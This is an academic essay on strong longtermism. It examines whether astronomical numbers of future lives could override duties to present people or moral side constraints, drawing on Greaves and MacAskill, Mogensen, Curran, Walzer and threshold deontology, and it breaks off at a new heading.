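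Longtermists can also reject consequentialism. Balwit says that she is not a utilitarian and that Bostrom is not a consequentialist. She complains that Torres quotes Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be the first four priorities but omits its opening words, which limit it to standard utilitarians. Without those words, which supply the third step of the argument, Bostrom appears to be saying what everyone ought to do. Torres replies that the target was always the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he holds it, and that Bostrom's work as a whole points towards that view. That is a fair answer if the aim is to criticise a utilitarian form of longtermism, but it gives no reason to attribute the conclusion to people who reject utilitarianism.

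Balwit's other replies concern how longtermists behave and reason. She says that many give to charity or avoid meat, and that they work to prevent wars and pandemics. They have written about the dangers of following expected value too literally, and their organisations publish advice against doing harm for good ends. They also take seriously that their moral theory may be wrong, which makes them wary of acts that only one theory would justify. She thinks critics who take longtermism to justify something that would damage the long-run future have probably misunderstood it.

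The good character of present longtermists gives some reassurance about what they will do, but not about what later followers might do, which is the point of Singer's remark about Marx. Doubt about which moral theory is right is a more promising safeguard, but it may fail if people weigh each theory by how much is at stake according to it. A theory that counts 10¹⁶ future lives could then outweigh all the others, even for someone who thought it was probably false. The doubt restrains people only if they also refuse to let the theory with the highest stakes decide.

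Balwit also objects that Torres treats academic papers as if they were advice for everyday life. She points out that philosophers who write about runaway trolleys don't alarm people in this way. Torres answers that people who study existential risk set out to change the world and already influence very powerful people. Torres's answer seems right for papers that recommend priorities for spending or policy, but less convincing for a paper that explores what follows from one moral theory.

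The deeper disagreement is about whether a theory rejects bad acts for the right reasons. Beckstead wrote in his dissertation that, other things being equal, it seemed plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so the ripple effects might be larger. Balwit replies that other things are not equal, because a donation goes much further in poor countries, and that Beckstead himself gave to the global poor. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable. Torres finds this defence unsettling, since poor people would then get help only because helping them is cheap. Torres argues that a theory that required killing babies would be badly wrong even if practical considerations always counted against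 doing it.

Torres has found a real weakness in any reply that says only that atrocities don't work. Most people think the president must not kill everyone in Germany, even if the attack were certain to succeed, because those people have a right not to be killed. But this too is an objection to consequentialism in general. To object to longtermism specifically, the critic has to explain what the enormous numbers add.

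### What the enormous numbers add

Counting all potential future lives removes any practical limit on the harm that a benefit could outweigh. Killing 99% of the people now alive would mean about eight billion deaths. If the survivors eventually recovered and the future held 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected ten billion lives, so on this reasoning the killing would be worth doing to achieve that reduction. A consequentialist who counts only present people could never reach this conclusion, because there aren't enough present people to save.

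They also make doubt less of a restraint. Popper and Berlin were writing about people who were certain of their goal, and someone who came to doubt that communism was the end of history would lose the justification for killing on its behalf. Häggström's president believes the lunatic will almost certainly fail, but the calculation still favours the attack. Persuading him that the chance of success is ten times smaller would not change his decision as long as he kept counting 10¹⁶ lives.

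Finally, such large numbers weaken the usual consequentialist reasons for not doing harm. A utilitarian can say that the surgeon should not kill the visitor because people would become afraid of hospitals, and many more would die untreated. Fear, grief and lost trust are serious harms when five lives are at stake, but they hardly count beside ten billion lives unless they also affect the distant future.

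But if such effects do reach the distant future, the same arithmetic makes them enormously important. If there were more than a one in a million chance that destroying Germany would start a war that ended humanity, the attack would increase the total risk of extinction. The president would then have a decisive reason against it, even without counting the German deaths.

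## If an option is best for the long run, must we take it?

The case for attacking Germany assumes that if an attack would have the best expected result, the president may or must order it. Most people reject that kind of reasoning in ordinary life. Someone with two healthy kidneys could give one to a stranger who will die without it. The result would be better, but few people think the person has to do it, and almost nobody thinks a surgeon may take the kidney by force. Philosophers call the freedom to keep the kidney a personal prerogative, which is permission to favour one's own life and projects over greater benefits to others. The ban on taking it is a side constraint, a moral limit on what anyone may do to people, even for a better result.

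That an option is best does not mean we must take it, because prerogatives may permit us to choose otherwise and side constraints may forbid it. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson uses the word "longtermism" only for a claim about which options are best, whereas Greaves and MacAskill also defend a claim about our duty to choose them.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Their argument for the claim about duty has two premises and a conclusion:

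1. If a great deal of value depends on a decision, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and any prerogatives involved are fairly minor, people ought to choose an option that is at least near-best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

Together with the claim about options, this implies deontic strong longtermism, the view that people making those decisions ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. What someone ought to do, in this sense, depends on what they have reason to believe at the time, so a donor who backs a sensible project that later fails has done nothing wrong.

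Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with examples in which high stakes change what people ought to do. Kant held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most readers think he was wrong because the friend's life matters so much more than the lie. In wartime, people plausibly lose their usual freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families or even avoid serious danger. The premise also closely resembles Singer's 1972 principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who, like Crary, doubts that outcomes have an overall value would not accept the premise as it stands, but would still have to explain why minor constraints give way when the stakes are very high. Greaves and MacAskill expect any such explanation to lead to a similar conclusion.

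The premise is modest, since it is compatible with torture always being wrong and with saving one's own child always being permissible. The comparison with war is less reassuring, because wars end, while an emergency created by the size of the future would last as long as people could still influence a very large future. The prerogatives it overrides might not return for many generations.

Greaves and MacAskill think the second premise is clearest for people who have already decided how much to give and are choosing where. Supporting one charity instead of another breaks no side constraint and costs the donor nothing extra. Choosing a career to benefit the far future may involve some sacrifice, but not one that anyone has a near-absolute right to refuse. They find it less clear how much of their income people should give, or how much a society should spend on the far future. They also say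 the stakes are high enough at least on their two larger estimates of future lives, 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸. On the estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, AI safety was the only open option that beat bednets, and its advantage depended on their own judgment of what the money would achieve.

Whether the argument could justify extreme means depends heavily on the condition about side constraints. *Staking Our Future* discusses Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 version, which relied on a broader principle that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so one ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen explains that this means we should violate someone's rights if doing so achieves enough good. Häggström's president could have used that principle to defend his attack. He cannot use the 2021 version, whose first premise doesn't apply because killing everyone in Germany violates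 a serious side constraint. For the same reason, the 2021 version is not an argument against the attack either.

### The guillotine

Greaves and MacAskill discuss atrocities in a single note. They consider the possibility that the French Revolution had good long-term consequences because it made the world more liberal and democratic, and they think strong longtermism would still not justify the guillotine, for at least two reasons. First, serious side constraints are much more likely than minor ones to be absolute or nearly so, and at the very least it takes more than a better expected result to justify violating them. Second, when violating a serious constraint would help the long-term future, people can almost always do a similar amount of good without violating it. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

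Someone who only maximises expected value could accept the point about alternatives and still choose extreme means. Suppose a reign of terror would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, and peaceful reform would achieve 95% of that reduction. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the terror would save five billion more lives in expectation than peaceful reform, before subtracting the people it killed. A maximiser would choose the terror, although most people would call the two benefits similar.

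Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion, however, requires only that we choose a near-best option, and peaceful reform would be one. Nobody would then have a duty to set up the guillotine, but whether anyone would be permitted to do so depends on the side constraint. In the rare cases where no harmless alternative is near-best, what we must do depends on whether that constraint is absolute or, as threshold deontologists believe, can be overridden when enough is at stake.

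### Small chances for very many people

Mogensen argues that high stakes don't always create a duty, even when no prerogative or side constraint applies. He uses T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers it annoys.

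One could reply that rescuing Jones has the better result because no amount of annoyance is as bad as his pain. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Relieving a very large number of people of slightly milder pain would be better than relieving Jones. Relieving an even larger number of people of pain slightly milder than that would be better still, and so on, until the last step is sparing a vast number of viewers annoyance. If each outcome is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, so with enough viewers, leaving Jones to suffer has the better result.

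A similar chain doesn't show that we ought to leave him there, because we can be required to choose one option over a second, and the second over a third, without being required to choose the first over the third. We ought to divert a runaway train from five people towards one, even though it will kill that one. We also ought to let the train kill the five rather than save them by pushing someone in front of it, even if the person we pushed would survive with terrible injuries. But if we could save the five either by diverting the train towards someone or by pushing that same person in front of it, it doesn't follow that we ought to divert it, since the person would survive the push.

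Mogensen offered this example against the 2019 principle, but it also seems to count against the 2021 version. Leaving Jones where he is would not violate a side constraint in the usual sense, and rescuing him requires no sacrifice from the rescuer. Yet it seems permissible to rescue him even when leaving him would be better.

Mogensen doesn't think the example does much damage to longtermism, since people in the future may lose their lives, not just an hour of football. Each of them usually gets only a tiny chance of benefiting from what we do now, but Mogensen finds it incredible that helping one identified person for certain might take priority over tiny chances for any number of others. If it did, we would have to treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating an entire population, even if the vaccine saved billions of lives.

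Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, takes the problem more seriously. Anti-aggregative views limit how far small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. On the strictest views, the person with the most to lose always comes first. More moderate views allow benefits to be added up when the harms are similarly serious, so preventing ten severe disabilities can outweigh preventing one death, but preventing headaches cannot, however many there are. In Heikkinen's main example, Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. On any anti-aggregative view, she should save the life. Heikkinen thinks these views conflict so deeply with longtermism that longtermists should argue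 against them instead of trying to accommodate them.

Lisa's choice is between a life and minor ailments, whereas most longtermist projects aim to prevent deaths. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a closer comparison. A philanthropist named Arthur can either treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or fund research into AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. This lowers the expected number of deaths from 100 to 50, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation, while the treatment saves about ten.

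Curran argues that Arthur must treat the ten patients. Each would almost certainly die otherwise, whereas the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by only five in ten million. She adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. If it would be wrong for someone to refuse a small burden that would spare another person a much larger one, then the small burden doesn't count against the larger one, however many people bear it. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a tiny chance that a car will kill him, but it would be wrong not to cross and help. On this test, the citizens' tiny risks of death don't add up to outweigh the patients' near-certain deaths.

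Someone could answer that we should consider the people who will actually die, not everyone's chances beforehand. Curran accepts that this makes a difference when risks are independent. If each of 100 million people separately faced a one in a million risk, about a hundred would die, and Arthur could tell the patients that he had let them die to save about fifty others. This answer also seems to cover most vaccination campaigns. But the AI catastrophe will kill either everyone in the country or nobody. Arthur can be 99.99995% sure that his research money will make no difference to who lives, so he can't offer the patients that justification. Curran therefore thinks scepticism about aggregation makes it wrong even to choose the research.

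In another paper, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a family of moral theories concerned with what we can justify to each individual.

A drawback of Curran's position is that it makes the number of people at risk irrelevant. If the catastrophe threatened 10¹⁴ people instead of 100 million, the research would save 50 million lives in expectation, and Arthur would still have to treat the ten patients. He would also have to treat them if it threatened only the eight billion people now alive and the research would save 4,000 in expectation. Anyone who thinks it can be right to pay for asteroid defences that reduce everyone's risk very slightly will find this hard to accept. A project that reduced the risk by several percentage points might pass the test, since people may be permitted to refuse a 5% chance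 of death to save a stranger. But it would have to be far more effective than any project Greaves and MacAskill describe.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that anti-aggregative views would excuse people from too many duties. Fighting for Britain in the Second World War, voting, joining an important protest or cutting one's carbon emissions gives each other person only a tiny expected benefit. Yet people clearly have a duty to act in at least some such cases, and the natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. However, Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, so the choice between spending on the near and the far future may differ in a way that matters.

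The concession is important because Arthur's ten patients are the kind of people missing from the examples. But most donors don't face a choice like his. Someone who buys bednets doesn't know which children they will save, so they can't appeal to the claims of identified patients. They can still appeal to the near certainty that a large distribution of bednets will save somebody, whereas someone who gives towards preventing one catastrophe has no such assurance.

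### Better, but better for nobody in particular

Mogensen's main objection starts from the fact that almost anything we do to improve the distant future also changes who will live in it. If we act to make life happier in the year 3000, the people alive then will be different people from those who would otherwise have lived. They will not be better off than they would have been, because without our efforts they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

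In *Summary*, a short account of Mogensen's paper, Southan explains the objection with an imaginary woman named Hiroko. She can have a mildly happy child, a different and gloriously happy child, or no child, and she will be equally content whatever she chooses. If her only options were the mildly happy child and no child, it seems she could choose either. If they were the gloriously happy child and no child, she could still choose to have none. It is therefore unclear why having the mildly happy child would be wrong when all three options are open. Having the happier child would be better, but Hiroko seems to have no duty to do it.

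This is not a proof because, as Mogensen points out, permissions don't always combine this way. You may risk your life to save a stranger instead of keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch. You may also spend the afternoon playing video games instead of risking your life. But you may not break the promise in order to play video games. Mogensen claims only that people who think Hiroko must have the happier child need to explain why, and that the explanations he considers fail.

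To make sense of such cases, Mogensen borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's power to justify an act and its power to require one. Saving a life at great personal risk has high power to justify, since it is a good enough reason to break the promise, but low power to require, since nobody has to take the risk. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of a new life can justify creating it but can never require anyone to do so. He considers adding that the misery of a life not worth living does require people to prevent it.

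High stakes don't obviously change this. If Hiroko may have the mildly happy child once, Mogensen thinks she may presumably make the same choice repeatedly. The difference in value would grow without limit, but she would never have a duty to choose differently. The step from one choice to many seems doubtful, because a person may refuse any particular request for charity without being free to refuse them all, and the same could be true of opportunities to improve the future.

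The objection also leaves some duties to the far future in place. Mogensen directs it at projects that raise the average welfare of a future population without changing its size. If we have a duty to prevent lives not worth living, we have reason to prevent a permanent tyranny that would create billions of them. Extinction would also kill people who are already alive, but a duty based only on their deaths would be much weaker. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that spending would save about 80,000 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000.

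Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Almost all its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If that removed our duty to consider their welfare, governments would have almost no welfare-based duty to prevent centuries of damage, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly wrong. This is a strong reply to Mogensen, although he could still say that climate change harms people alive today and may make some later lives not worth living. But much of the damage will probably leave lives less good but still worth living. Anyone who thinks we have a duty to prevent that damage has to explain how we can owe something to people our choice does not make worse off.

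Even if Mogensen is right, his view gives only limited protection against extreme conclusions. It denies that we must neglect our duties to people alive now for the sake of the far future, but Southan says the far future could have enough justifying power to permit it. A person who chose not to work for the far future would have no such excuse and would have to fulfil those duties instead of playing video games. Someone worried about the attack on Germany therefore needs a side constraint to show that the president is not even permitted to carry it out.

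### A duty to help, but not to do the most good

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the duty for a different reason in "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", her chapter in the 2025 Oxford volume. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an online reply, quotes her main argument. She opposes the view that we have an unlimited duty to do good, with prerogatives that excuse us when it demands too much. Unruh thinks deontologists can hold that the duty is limited from the start. We must help others often enough, but we have some freedom in how we do it, and we need not choose what is best for others even when that would take little sacrifice. Working for the far future is then one of many ways to fulfil the duty.

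The reply uses a thought experiment in which pressing a button sends a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person. Pressing it requires no sacrifice, so it would hardly be decent for someone who has chosen to support music to refuse because the rescue does nothing for that cause. If a second button would help the arts and only one of the two will work, some people may think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the lifeguard button would also prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would be plainly indecent.

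These cases make it hard to believe that the size of the stakes never matters. They count less against a moderate version of Unruh's view, on which people have latitude in most of their giving but must help when they can certainly prevent a disaster without any sacrifice. The genocide button is certain to work, while a $10,000 gift to the far future may have one chance in ten billion of preventing a catastrophe.

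According to the reply, duty may also be the wrong focus. A good person with money to give wants to do what they have most reason to do, not only the minimum that morality demands. Unruh anticipates this point, and finds it unclear what difference the larger stakes make if helping people now and helping people later both go beyond duty. But longtermism can still guide people in a weaker sense, without requiring anything of them. The stakes could give someone a better reason to choose one of two optional acts, just as a volunteer may prefer the charity that does more good.

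The reply also discusses the philosopher David Wiggins, whose account of beneficence Unruh uses. Wiggins thinks that beneficence gives us no reason at all to commit an atrocity, even one with the best long-run results. Many people assume that we have such a reason but that a stronger reason against killing outweighs it. On that view, a large enough benefit might justify the atrocity. If Wiggins is right, a larger future does not strengthen the case for an atrocity, because the benefits to that future don't count in the atrocity's favour.

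### How much may a longtermist neglect people now?

Whether or not the stakes-sensitivity argument justifies atrocities, it clearly implies that donors should leave some people without help. If donors move a billion dollars from bednets to AI safety, about 250,000 people will die whom the bednets would have saved. Greaves and MacAskill think the money would do far more good in AI safety, but those deaths would be just as certain.

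Philosophers often respond to very demanding moral theories by limiting how much any person has to give up. Greaves and MacAskill say they have nothing to add to that debate, but note that even if there is an absolute cap on required sacrifice, today's society and the vast majority of people in rich countries seem to be nowhere near it. Greaves and colleagues similarly argue that efforts to help the far future are morally required because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. But a cap on sacrifice only lets donors keep more of their income. It does nothing for the child who would have slept under a bednet if a donor had spent the same gift differently.

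The word "near-best" leaves a little room for present needs. Suppose an option is near-best if it achieves 90% of the available benefit, and the effect of a gift is proportional to its size. Someone with $40,000 to give could then spend $4,000 on bednets, enough to save about one life, and still do what the argument requires. The other $36,000 would have to go towards the long run, even though it could save about nine more people if spent on bednets.

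Diminishing returns might also favour spending on the present, since the best projects for the far future may already be well funded. With 10¹⁴ future lives, bednets would become the better choice once further spending on AI safety was less than one four-thousandth as effective as Greaves and MacAskill estimate. With 10²⁴ lives, its effectiveness would have to fall below one forty-trillionth of their estimate, which almost no realistic amount of spending would cause.

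People can still have obligations that the argument doesn't override. Heikkinen points out that strong longtermism is meant to leave room for other considerations in decisions about family and friends. A parent who spent their children's food money on pandemic research could not defend this as a choice about how to spend a charitable budget. A foundation that had promised to pay for patients' treatment would break that promise if it moved the money elsewhere. The people most at risk of neglect are strangers to whom nobody has made a promise, including many of the world's poorest people.

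Side constraints still forbid harming these people. A donor who takes bed nets from families and sells the nets to pay for AI research may cause as many deaths as a donor who decides not to buy any. The stakes-sensitivity argument can support only the decision not to buy, because taking the nets violates a serious side constraint. Someone who judges acts only by their results, and expects the same results from both, has no reason to treat them differently.

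## Do moral constraints give way when the stakes are astronomical?

A side constraint against killing would stop Häggström's president from attacking Germany, but only if it holds no matter how much is at stake. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who introduced the term, left that open in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror" and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. Greaves and MacAskill also leave it open, saying only that serious constraints are more likely than minor ones to be absolute or nearly so. A nearly absolute constraint could still give way if 10¹⁴ future lives depend on what people do now.

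### Absolute constraints and thresholds

Philosophers often test constraints with the example of a hidden nuclear bomb that will kill many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist refuses to torture, whether the bomb threatens ten people or a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* quotes a saying Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish", as the motto of this position. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, says that perhaps the most common and forceful objection to absolutism is that it would allow catastrophes.

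An advantage of absolutism is that it doesn't depend on estimates of the future population. Someone who would not torture one person to save eight billion has no reason to change their mind on learning that 10¹⁴ more lives are at stake. But if killing one innocent person were the only way to prevent extinction, and were certain to work, the absolutist would have to let humanity die out. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider violating a constraint to avert disaster, and Bernard Williams thought such situations lay beyond morality. The encyclopedia treats both answers as evasions. Governments that plan for nuclear war and pandemics can hardly use either.

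The main alternative is threshold deontology. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of acts that holds only up to a threshold. Beyond it, consequences determine what is right. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in *Placing Blame* (1997), where he denied that one should allow a nuclear war rather than torture or kill one innocent person. Threshold deontologists usually set the threshold so high that they agree with absolutists in almost every real case.

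Larry Alexander, who wrote the encyclopedia entry with Moore, objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If people may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives, why not to save 900, and why not require 2,000? A threshold also has strange implications for cases just below it. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone puts one more person in danger, the killing becomes permissible and would save all 1,000.

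Moore compares the first problem to the puzzle about how many stones make a heap. Nobody can give the number, but heaps exist, and some collections of stones are clearly too small. This is a fair answer to where the threshold lies, but it helps less with the person dragged into danger, because even a blurred threshold makes a killing easier to justify as the numbers rise. A threshold deontologist could refuse to count anyone whom the agent endangered to reach the threshold. But when future lives count, people can raise the numbers without endangering anyone. A successful plan to settle the Solar System might raise the expected number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸, and killings that had fallen far short of the threshold would then pass it.

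If consequences alone decide beyond a threshold of a million lives, killing one person to save 999,999 is wrong, but killing 900,000 people to save a million is right. A sliding scale avoids this by requiring more benefit for a worse wrong, for example a million lives saved for each person killed. According to the encyclopedia, such a scale may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the harm the agent causes. If so, a large enough benefit will always outweigh that harm.

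### Britain in 1940

The best-known historical argument for a threshold comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer is not a consequentialist, and he holds that civilians have a right not to be attacked, which armies must respect even when this makes victory harder. His one exception is "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people rather than an ordinary defeat.

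Walzer thought Britain may have met both conditions after the fall of France in 1940. He considered Nazism a threat to everything decent in human life, and a German victory seemed close. Britain could strike Germany itself only with bombers, which were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. He concluded, with some hesitation, that the decision to bomb German cities might have been defensible at that time.

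Walzer argued that Britain's bombing of German cities stopped being defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, because a German victory was no longer imminent and Britain had other ways to fight. But the raids grew heavier, and most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. Walzer condemned these later raids, including the destruction of Dresden in February 1945. Some defenders argued that the bombing saved more lives than it took by shortening the war. Walzer rejected this argument because he found it monstrous to kill hundreds of thousands of civilians when a larger but unknown number of people might otherwise die.

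Walzer's threshold therefore depends on the kind of evil people face and how close it is, rather than on a set number of lives. Extinction is surely the right kind of evil, but Häggström's lunatic has only a one in a million chance of causing it, and a danger that unlikely is not imminent in Walzer's sense. Moore's threshold was also meant for disasters that will happen unless someone acts, and neither philosopher says that a million tiny risks of disaster add up to a disaster.

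### A threshold of a million lives

Suppose a threshold deontologist does measure the stakes by expected value, thinks it permissible to kill an innocent person to save a million lives, and counts each of 10¹⁴ future lives the same as a present one. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would then save a million lives in expectation (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸), which is enough to override the constraint against killing. The table gives the smallest cut in risk that reaches the threshold for various estimates of the number of lives at stake.

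| Lives lost if humanity dies out now | Threshold of 1 million lives | Threshold of 1 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 50 billion (20% risk in every century) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Almost any act that lowers the risk of extinction even slightly could meet the lower threshold when 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that each $1 million spent cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100 million. An heir who murdered a relative to give a $1 million inheritance to AI safety would meet the threshold exactly. Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't cover murder, but a threshold deontologist who accepts their estimate still has to explain why the heir acts wrongly.

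If the threshold rises to a billion lives, the heir only needs to inherit $1 billion. A sliding scale is better at ruling out large atrocities. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the attack on Germany saves about 120 lives in expectation for each person it kills, far short of the required million. With 10²⁴, it saves about 12 billion for each person killed, which is more than enough, and a large enough estimate of future lives would meet any fixed ratio. The sliding scale also doesn't stop the heir, who kills only one person.

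### Ways to keep the constraint in place

One solution, based on Walzer's conditions, is to let a constraint give way only when the danger is imminent and highly probable. This would stop both Häggström's president and the heir. But the last chance to prevent a danger can come long before the danger itself. If a slow poison will kill everyone in fifty years unless someone acts this week, waiting until the deaths are near would be pointless. So it seems better to ask whether this is the last chance to act than whether the deaths are imminent.

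Requiring a high probability of disaster has an odd result. If the danger must be more likely than not, a 51% chance that a million people will die could justify killing someone, but a 40% chance that everyone alive will die could not, even though the expected number of deaths is over six thousand times higher. Applied to milder constraints, the requirement would also rule out ordinary public health measures, such as quarantining travellers who are probably healthy because a few of them may be carrying a dangerous disease. A threshold deontologist can allow quarantine by requiring a high probability only for grave wrongs such as killing, and letting smaller dangers justify smaller restrictions.

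Requiring that a killing be necessary is less effective than it seems. Greaves and MacAskill point out that harmless alternatives almost always exist, but the heir can reply that the stolen inheritance would add to any lawful donations, so no donation makes the murder redundant. A stricter rule would permit the killing only if humanity will die out without it and survive with it. The heir cannot meet that condition, because the gift has only one chance in 100 million of making the difference. But the stricter rule would also forbid killing an innocent person to stop a catastrophe that was 95% likely, which many people who believe in thresholds would permit.

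Another solution is an anti-aggregative view, which limits how far different people's claims add up. On the strictest such views, however, even a million people facing certain death could not outweigh one victim, so the constraint would be absolute. The encyclopedia adds that if harms to different people never add up, there is no reason to save five people from a runaway trolley rather than one.

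On a more moderate view, a million near-certain deaths could reach the threshold, but 10¹⁴ tiny chances could not. This view gives plausible answers about the heir, but it depends on judging claims by each person's prospects before the act. If a killing turned out to prevent extinction, everyone who lived afterwards would owe their life to it, and their claims would look very different. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both perspectives. Judging by prospects gives weight to irrelevant information about who people are, while judging by outcomes gives counterintuitive answers about activities that impose small risks on many people.

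One could also give less weight to people who will exist only if the act succeeds, but a modest discount changes little when there are so many of them. If each counts for a thousandth of a living person, 10¹⁴ future lives still count for 100 billion, and cutting the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000 would reach a threshold of a million. Each would have to count for less than 1/12,500 of a living person before they mattered less in total than the eight billion people now alive. A discount that steep would give governments little reason to protect future people whose identities depend on policy choices, such as those about climate. The discount also wouldn't apply to people who will exist either way, so a killing that slightly reduced the risk of a permanent tyranny could still pass the threshold.

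The most direct solution is to ignore small probabilities when deciding whether a constraint gives way. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, give an example that counts against any single cut-off. You are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. You then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Clearly you should think again, but with a fixed cut-off you would ignore both dangers. A threshold deontologist could avoid this by counting small chances of doing harm but not letting small chances of preventing harm justify a killing. That fits the common view that harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them.

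But a cut-off has other problems. Suppose a city of one million people has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a flood that would kill everyone there, and the government needs to take some land without the owner's consent to build a barrier. The barrier would save 500 lives a year in expectation, but under a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the government would have to ignore them. Here too, it seems better to apply the cut-off only to grave wrongs. Plans made up of many acts are harder to deal with. Suppose each of a thousand killings cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Each killing falls below the cut-off, but together they cut the risk by 1 in 100. If the cut-off applies to the whole plan, someone could make killings easier to justify by proposing more of them.

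All of these rules produce awkward cases, but mostly when they are applied to every kind of decision. A rule that permits killing innocent people only to avert a highly probable catastrophe, when no other adequate means remain, still lets governments buy vaccines and track asteroids, because neither violates a serious constraint. A sharp cutoff at "highly probable" is hard to justify in theory, but so is any other threshold. In practice, the rule is weak because it depends on the agent's own judgment of the danger. It stops a president who believes the lunatic will almost certainly fail, but not one who wrongly believes the world is about to end. A leader who thinks the danger will last for centuries could also declare an emergency that never ended, whereas Walzer could name the events that ended Britain's emergency.

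### Paralysis

If tiny chances of preventing harm can add up to override a constraint, tiny chances of causing harm may add up too. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that they do, and that the usual constraints against doing harm then forbid almost everything we do.

They begin with someone driving to the supermarket for milk. By slightly delaying other drivers, the trip changes which children some of them conceive, and those children affect other people's lives and conceptions. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. As the changes spread through later generations, one trip may cause hundreds or thousands of deaths, and it will probably prevent about as many.

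A consequentialist can treat these deaths and rescues as cancelling out, but people who believe in constraints usually can't, because they think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than either the reasons against allowing it or the reasons to help people. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for $1. A low total saves someone's life, and any other total kills someone. On the usual view of constraints, you should not roll, because a chance of saving one person doesn't make up for a chance of killing another.

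Suppose that a death you cause counts ten times as much as a death you allow or a life you save. If a trip to buy milk causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 others, its score is −1,000 + 100, or −900. If you stay at home, you allow the 100 deaths the trip would have prevented but spare the 100 people it would have killed, so the score is −100 + 100, or zero. The milk is worth far too little to change the result. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people do, so it seems they should do as little as possible.

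The calculation gives no extra weight to saving people through one's own actions. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this with another case, in which you have the only vial of a drug and can use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You clearly ought to let the five be saved, which suggests that bringing about a benefit yourself matters no more than allowing it.

They present the conclusion that people should sit still until they starve as absurd, so that defenders of constraints have to reject one of the steps. It doesn't seem enough to object that most of the harm comes about through other people's free choices, because it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even though the dictator decides how to use them, and even if a competitor would otherwise sell them. A long and mysterious chain of causes doesn't help either. If a magician tells you that pressing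 a button will start a machine of unknown workings and leave someone in the front row dead, you still kill that person by pressing it.

MacAskill and Mogensen's argument is weaker on whether keeping still avoids doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you seem to have killed them, not merely let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not totally confident that their argument supports keeping still. They reply that this case seems unusual, and that if keeping still does not avoid doing harm, some other way of life probably does, and it would be almost as unattractive.

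The escape they favour is to work for the long-term future. If an act is likely enough to improve that future, its expected benefits may greatly outweigh the harm it does. But this permits only acts with that aim. Southan explains that people would have to do little except work on extending humanity's lifespan or improving later lives. Believers in constraints would then have to accept a morality as demanding as consequentialism. An absolutist could not use this escape, because it relies on benefits outweighing the harm a person does. Someone who saw a substantial chance of a terrible future might not be able to use it either, since helping humanity survive would also make that future more likely.

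### Unruh's reply

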